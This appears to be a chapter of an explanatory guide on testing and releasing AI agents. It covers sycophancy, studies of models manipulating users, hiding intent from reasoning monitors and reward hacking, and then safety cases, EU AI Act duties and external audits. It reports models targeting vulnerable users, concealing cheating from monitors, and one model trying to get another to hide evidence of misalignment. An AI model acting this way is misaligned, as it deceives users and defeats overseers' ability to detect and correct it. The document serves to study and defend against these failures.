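| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off; some worried more about tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy in the release process | None existed |

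OpenAI ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not explicitly flag it.

Managers therefore had to choose between acting on good test results and acting on a few testers' unease. They released the model because users in the trial had responded well, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured approval partly through the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used to reward the model. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well in it.

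OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

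The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, run an early trial with volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

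Letting testers' impressions block a release can hold back good updates, because some of them will also feel strange at first. The shop can reduce this risk by treating such an impression as a reason to build a test. If an employee finds a new agent "too nice", engineers can give it 50 late refund requests from insistent customers and count how many it pays.

### Experiments on training for approval

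Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this problem in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used reinforcement learning to train models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

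An average over all users would barely reveal such behaviour. If the shop's agent exploited 2% of customers and treated the rest well, its average satisfaction score could stay the same or rise. The researchers also tried filtering out bad responses with a model grader and adding safety training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

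Models played the users in these experiments, and the models being trained are now old, so the results show what the incentive can produce rather than how often it does in practice. The GPT-4o case has since shown that ratings from real people can contribute to a milder form of the problem. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor reports that its model singled out vulnerable users, but the averages they published cannot rule that out. A deployer can check for this by comparing the agent's behaviour across groups of customers, including those who give unusually high ratings.

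### Why penalising bad reasoning can hide it

If an agent's reasoning shows that it plans to break a rule, a developer might be tempted to penalise the reasoning. Suppose the customer with the overdue lamp threatens a bad review. Suppose also that, in training, the agent earns 1 point for a satisfied customer, and a grader subtracts 2 points if the agent states in its reasoning that it intends to break the refund policy.

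| What the agent does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pays, and writes that it is giving in to the threat | 1 | −1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Pays, and leaves the threat out of its reasoning | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes an open violation the worst choice, but a concealed violation still receives a higher reward than a refusal. Training can therefore teach the agent to omit the statement while still making the payment. The shop would then have the same number of forbidden refunds and less evidence of why the agent made them.

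Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning may keep misbehaving while its reasoning text reveals less. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, likewise warn that penalising particular content pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

In a later experiment, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor. In 86.3% of runs, the model produced code that passed those tests but failed hidden ones, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught only 1.4% of these cases. The researchers chose this version of the model because it hid its failures, so the figures show how thoroughly a model can conceal them but do not estimate how common this is.

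OpenAI says it hides reasoning from the automated graders that help set rewards. This removes the direct incentive to write innocent-looking reasoning, but only if the training software works as intended. In May 2026, OpenAI researchers published an investigation into the effects of accidentally grading reasoning.

### When training on outputs affects the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. If training teaches the refund agent never to mention a customer's threat in its messages, the agent may also stop mentioning threats in its reasoning. Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment learned from training on outputs alone can carry over to tasks outside the training.

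Reasoning can also become uninformative without any pressure to conceal. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied what happens when a developer rewards the wrong thing. They trained three open models on three tasks, using for each task a correct reward and a faulty one that scored only the output.

| Task | Correct reward | Faulty reward |
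|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction within a word limit | Stay within the limit | Exceed the limit |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Give equal scores | Prefer the answer from a Gemini model |
| Write a program | Pass all ten tests | Pass some tests but not all |

The models trained on faulty rewards produced the unwanted behaviour in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for those trained on correct rewards. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the bad runs. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

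A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained something useful, such as a draft of the program. It did not detect more cases of favouritism towards Gemini, because the models rarely wrote about that preference.

These rewards were deliberately extreme, and a developer would quickly notice a model that nearly always exceeds its word limit. Smaller faults are harder to notice and may have similar effects. If the shop's developer rewarded customer satisfaction alone, the agent might keep reciting the 30-day rule in its reasoning while paying refunds after the deadline. Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the instructions, so the reward no longer contradicted them, and the monitor still did poorly for two of the three models.

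Training on results does not always make reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of planted hints. It measured detection with g-mean², on which random flagging can score up to 0.25. Depending on the training data, the score had risen by 0.06 to 0.17 at its peak within the first 300 steps. Over the next 500 steps, the further change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. Measuring the early gain at its peak probably overstates it slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

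Data that taught the models to follow instructions helped most. When Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of such training, the larger model's best score rose from 0.542 to 0.639. However, the gains went along with narrower, more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not reflect answers that depended more on the reasoning. A developer could therefore train a model to mention hints more reliably in its reasoning without getting a better account of how it reached its answer.

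The two studies are compatible, since Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers while Yan and Hewitt rewarded behaviour that the task did not require. Together they suggest that a developer should measure monitorability throughout training, even if no grader sees the reasoning.

### Training reasoning to be more informative

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that starts by identifying what a faulty reward encourages. After one round of training, a language model compares stored responses that received different rewards and writes eight possible descriptions of the reward. The developer adds each description to an untrained model's instructions and keeps the one that most improves the model's reward. A second round of training uses this description in half of the runs, but trains the model to produce the same reasoning without it.

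The monitor then caught 85% of bad runs instead of 18%, though false alarms also increased for some correctly trained models. The misbehaviour still occurred in 79% of runs, so the method's most useful product may be the description. One description read, "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." A developer who saw that could correct the reward and train again.

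Anwar and colleagues take a more general approach, which needs neither a monitor nor examples of misbehaviour. They reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. The model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o for the same prompt x, and pair i earns

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output and the sum runs over all n pieces of reasoning. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the average of all the pieces.

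Suppose the refund agent writes four pieces of reasoning about the lamp. If a refusal has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning that originally preceded it and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3. Before adjusting for length, the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability is 0.5 after all four, the reasoning doesn't help predict the decision and the reward is zero.

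The method focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how much the model can change which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without that limit, the model could earn the reward by using a private code in which, for example, "check the parcel" means "pay the refund".

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of damaged reasoning. The first model had learned to shorten its reasoning to save computing power. On a set of science questions, the method restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the savings. The second was the small programming model that had learned to evade a monitor. The third was a customer-support model that hid product defects. It had learned this from invented documents, some of which described a monitor and a threat of shutdown.

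| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: runs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support: denials when a defect exists | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Together, these changes cut undetected cheating from about 85% to about 17% of programming runs. They also cut undetected denials in customer support from about 34% to about 2% of conversations about defective products. Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more candid reasoning, because the training moved the models towards reasoning that already led to honest or correct outputs.

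The researchers created all three problems themselves, and they say it is not yet known whether the method works on natural failures in stronger agents. It is also unclear whether the gains would last through further training. A model could still learn to conceal things if a developer later rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Anwar and colleagues present this training as an addition to current practices that shield reasoning from direct pressure, which seems the right order of priority. Their method trains the reasoning by rewarding its link to the output, without showing the model which statements a monitor would flag. Until someone has tested the method on leading models, developers have good reason to keep hiding reasoning from ordinary graders. Developers should also keep at least one monitor out of training, because a monitor used to train the model is a poor test of the result.

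### Automated researchers that train away failures

Agents can also search for training methods that correct a model's faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that retrained models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the idea to ten failures. Its automated researchers, built on Claude, proposed training methods and data, tested the results on public benchmarks and tried again.

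Anthropic reports that Claude found fixes for all ten failures. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's safety score and the target, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, if a model deceived users in 40% of test cases and the target was zero, the automated researchers would have reduced the rate to 6% and the human researchers to 32%. Such a comparison depends on how much time and computing each group had.

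A search over many training methods can overfit to its benchmarks, just as repeated edits to instructions can. The team therefore tested the best methods on benchmarks withheld from the search, with Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. The methods worked in all three tests.

This is good evidence that the fixes did not merely exploit the original benchmarks. The larger models matter because a developer would want to develop a fix on a small model, where it is cheaper, before applying it to a large one. But 4.7 times is a small increase compared with the difference in size between a small research model and a leading one. Anthropic says that the fixes did not degrade the models' other abilities, while the researchers say more cautiously in their summary that the fixes "largely" preserved them.

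Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. An automated researcher of this kind could have worked on GPT-4o's sycophancy only after someone had recognised the problem and chosen a test for it. Developers should repeat their monitorability tests after applying such a fix, because training can lower a deception score by making the deception harder to detect.

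## Release decisions, legal duties and outside checks

A test score alone does not determine whether an agent should go live. If the refund agent explains a refusal badly in 0.5% of simulated conversations, one manager may release it and another may hold it back, and each can justify that choice after seeing the result. An organisation can avoid this by writing a release rule before the tests begin. The rule needs a threshold, a named person who decides, a condition for withdrawing the agent, and a forecast that staff check after release.

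### A release rule for the refund agent

| Part of the rule | What the shop writes down |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The agent may refund up to $200 per order. It serves 2% of customers, chosen at random, and the old version serves the rest. |
| Threshold for serious violations | No duplicate payment, payment to the wrong person or unapproved refund above $200 in 3,000 simulated conversations |
| Threshold for lesser violations | At most 30 wrongly refused or badly explained refunds in the same conversations |
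| Decision | The head of customer service decides, and the rule gives her name. The engineers who built the agent advise her. |
| Withdrawal | Any member of the support team may switch all customers back to the old version. They must do so after one confirmed serious violation, or if nobody reviews a serious alert within 30 minutes. |
| Forecast | Engineers record the expected rate of each violation before release and compare it with the rate in the first 3,000 live conversations. |

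By the 3/n rule, an agent that passes could still commit a serious violation in up to about one in 1,000 conversations. If it serves 2% of customers, that is at most about one violation every five days, so the release rule permits only a small release at first. Engineers must also report every batch of tests they run, so that they can't keep testing until one batch shows no violations and report only that one.

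A strict rule will sometimes reject a good agent. One that commits a serious violation once in 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of passing the tests and the same chance of completing 3,000 live conversations without a violation. It passes both stages about 55% of the time. The shop can accept this because the old version still works and the head of customer service can release the agent again once engineers find and repair the fault. For the same reasons, the rule lets many people stop the agent but only one person release it.

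Suppose the tests find 15 lesser violations, so the forecast is 0.5%, and staff then find 30 in the first 3,000 live conversations, a rate of 1%. If the true rates were equal, a gap this wide or wider would appear about 4% of the time. The agent is still within the threshold, but the tests were probably too easy. The head of customer service should rely less on the next forecast until the engineers know why this one was wrong.

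Developers of large models divide the release decision among more people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework forbids the release of a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. The framework makes clear who decides, but careful people could disagree about what is sufficient. In August 2026 OpenAI called these rules outdated and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

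### Safety cases

Counting violations is a poor guide to failures so serious that one would be too many. For those, a developer needs both test results and an argument for why the failure will not happen. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers became interested in them.

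OpenAI made its own proposal for safety cases in September 2026, after a summer in which it had delayed some work for lack of evidence. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in and the growing abilities of its Astra model had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's plan to hold back its largest reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI therefore required evidence in favour of the run before starting it, whereas a developer would ordinarily go ahead unless someone had evidence against it.

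A safety case states what that evidence must show. The outline below is an invented example for a large training run, built around the three safeguards OpenAI named.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How a critic could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The run is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the test systems. | The three claims below, taken together | The safeguards could all fail for the same reason. |
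| Alignment: the model will rarely try to leave its environment. | Scenario tests, replays and smaller training runs | The model recognised the tests, or a larger run changes its behaviour. |
| Monitoring: staff will notice an attempt in time to stop it. | Replays of past incidents, planted violations and measured response times | A new kind of attempt may leave nothing suspicious in the record. |
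| Containment: an attempt that nobody notices will still fail. | Specialists' attempts to break out, and checks of the network settings | An engineer may change a setting after the check. |

The argument depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. If each of the three fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But a model that tries to break out may also be good at hiding the attempt. If monitoring fails half the time in such cases, the combined rate is one in 200. If containment also fails half the time, it is one in 40. A developer with accurate figures for each safeguard could therefore underestimate the combined failure rate by a factor of 25 by assuming independence.

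A critic can also dispute what a piece of evidence means. In its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because the models could have learned to evade detection. This concern arose partly from incidents OpenAI had reported, in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. The fall in flags between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is therefore good evidence for the alignment claim only if the developer can also show that its monitors still work. METR argues that conventional pre-release testing cannot establish this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

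*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists three further obstacles. The method was at an early stage, nobody knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities, and both developers and regulators lacked the capacity to review safety cases properly. The lack of review capacity may be the easiest to neglect. The company that wants to go ahead usually writes the case, so it has a reason to stop looking for objections too soon. A safety case is more useful if a reviewer who did not write it has the time to look for flaws in it and the authority to reject it.

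A page is enough for the refund agent. The shop claims that the agent will not pay out more than $200 on an order without approval, and its best evidence is the code of the refund tool. It also claims that the agent explains refusals fairly, but its only evidence for that is the simulated conversations and staff reviews. Writing the two claims side by side makes it obvious that the evidence for the second is much weaker.

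### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law can require an organisation to keep some of this evidence. Most of the duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that evaluate job applicants or people's creditworthiness. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. But if the shop built a second agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the duties below would apply to that agent because it would evaluate creditworthiness.

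The Act distinguishes the provider of a system from its deployer. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under their own name. They need not have developed the model. The shop would therefore be both provider and deployer of the credit agent, even though it rents the model.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
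| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period, monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify others if it presents a risk. |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. |
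| 43 | Provider | Assess the system again after a substantial modification. |

The logs under Article 12 serve three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

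These articles require logs of events but do not explicitly require anyone to store a model's reasoning text. The shop could comply by recording the customer's data, the agent's tool calls, the decision and any approval. That is a sensible minimum, since reasoning text can be incomplete or misleading, but with only those records an investigator may not be able to tell why the agent refused someone credit.

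Six months can also be too short. If a customer complains after eight months, the shop may have lawfully deleted the only record of her application. The shop should base its retention period on how long people have to dispute a decision, within the limits of data protection law.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The duties do not yet apply to the credit agent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

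| Kind of high-risk system | Earlier date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 stayed the same, but their start dates moved. The postponement does not mention Articles 43 and 72, but these apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have moved to the later dates. In practice, the shop therefore has until December 2027 for these duties too.

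The original Act would have had the European Commission impose a common template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties begin. A provider that waits for the template will have little time to build the logging that the plan depends on.

A system already in use before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the shop released its credit agent in mid-2027 and never changed the design significantly, the agent could stay outside the rules indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to avoid large improvements to old systems, although few agents are likely to go for years without a change of model.

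### When a revised system needs a new assessment

Once the Act applies to the credit agent, each revision may require the shop to assess the agent again. A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

| Change to the credit agent | Likely result |
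|---|---|
| The shop corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions. | No new assessment, because neither compliance nor purpose changes |
| It replaces the model, as the original assessment planned, and the new one passes the tests set out there. | Probably no new assessment |
| It replaces the model without having planned to, and the new one makes more errors with some groups of applicants. | New assessment, because compliance may suffer |
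| It starts to use the agent to screen job applicants. | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

Article 43 adds an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. An agent that writes notes after each task and reads them before the next is arguably such a system. The shop could specify that the agent may add notes about how to read unfamiliar payslips but not about credit limits, and that it must still pass a fixed set of regression tests every week. A statement that the agent "may improve with experience" would not specify any changes in advance.

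The exception therefore benefits a provider that plans its revisions and how it will test them. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI has a similar effect because it matches the depth of each review to the risk of the change. In both cases, the shop needs a record of what changed, when, and which tests it ran.

The shop also depends on the developer of its rented model. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The shop should use this agreement to require the developer to give notice before changing the model. Otherwise, an update could substantially modify the credit agent without anyone at the shop knowing.

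### Why outsiders see so little

Regulators, auditors and researchers can check a developer's account only against evidence they can obtain, and they usually lack the conversations from real use and the model's raw reasoning.

Developers have good reasons to withhold both users' conversations and models' raw reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll point out that users' conversations are private, so laboratories usually cannot share them. People ask chatbots about illnesses and debts, and removing their names does not always hide their identities. Raw reasoning is commercially valuable because a competitor could use it to train its own model. It may also contain confidential instructions or describe how to attack a system.

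These reasons justify strict limits on copying and publishing the material. They are weaker reasons for keeping all outsiders from examining it, since a developer can often let someone check a claim without handing over the data. For example, the developer could run an outsider's grader on private conversations inside its own systems and release only the counts. The outsider would still have to trust that the developer used the right conversations, but could test this by adding invented conversations with known violations and checking whether the counts include them.

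Replaying public conversations is another partial substitute, though a weak one for agents. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers improve it by checking open collections of conversations, shared with users' consent, against their own private data. Outsiders would then know which failures a public collection can predict, without any private conversations leaving the company.

The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office power to order companies it supervises to provide access to their systems, explain them and retain data. The Office could perhaps use these powers to obtain reasoning that a company has stored, although the Omnibus does not mention reasoning. The Office supervises most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, while national authorities would normally supervise the shop's credit agent. In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028, but auditors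 will be able to examine earlier decisions only if the company has kept the records.

### Three examples of outside access

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the risks from agents that AI developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR states in the public report that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot see the removed passages, but they have METR's judgement of whether those passages mattered.

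METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, went further inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms:

| Question | What the parties agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the review? | One researcher from each organisation |
| What could they examine? | OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff's knowledge |
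| How did OpenAI protect its secrets? | The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. |
| Who received the full results? | OpenAI received a 61-page report. |
| What could the public read? | A broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information |
| Could the reviewers disclose what OpenAI had removed? | Not independently, unlike in some earlier evaluations |

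Two researchers took about three weeks to find several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and security that its agents could have exploited. This is a strong argument for this kind of access. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed faults in the software around it.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the faults affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the repairs. The review covers the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding that system during the visit. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that the current system does not have the same faults. A short return visit to retest each repair would resolve much of this uncertainty.

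Some of the secrecy was reasonable. AI companies fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, and publishing details of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. The restriction on disclosing redactions is harder to justify, because readers could learn from a statement like the one in METR's earlier report whether the missing material affected the conclusions, and no secrets would be revealed. METR and Redwood say they expect more transparency in future evaluations.

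When the UK's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it could read the model's raw reasoning. The Stack reports that AISI found this reasoning more compressed than before and sometimes harder to interpret. Summaries could not have shown this, because the model that writes them also tidies the text.

However, Exame reported that OpenAI had made a temporary request that only its own models process the full reasoning, which limited how AISI could analyse the text. OpenAI had an understandable interest in keeping the text off other companies' servers, but an evaluator that can use only the developer's models may inherit their blind spots. AISI could instead run an open model on its own computers, which would give it an independent monitor without exposing the text to competitors.

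Unlike these evaluators, the shop holds the complete records of its agent's conversations. It can let an auditor read them on its premises, under a confidentiality agreement and with customers' names removed. The auditor should choose the sample, because the shop could leave out conversations in which a refund went to the wrong person.
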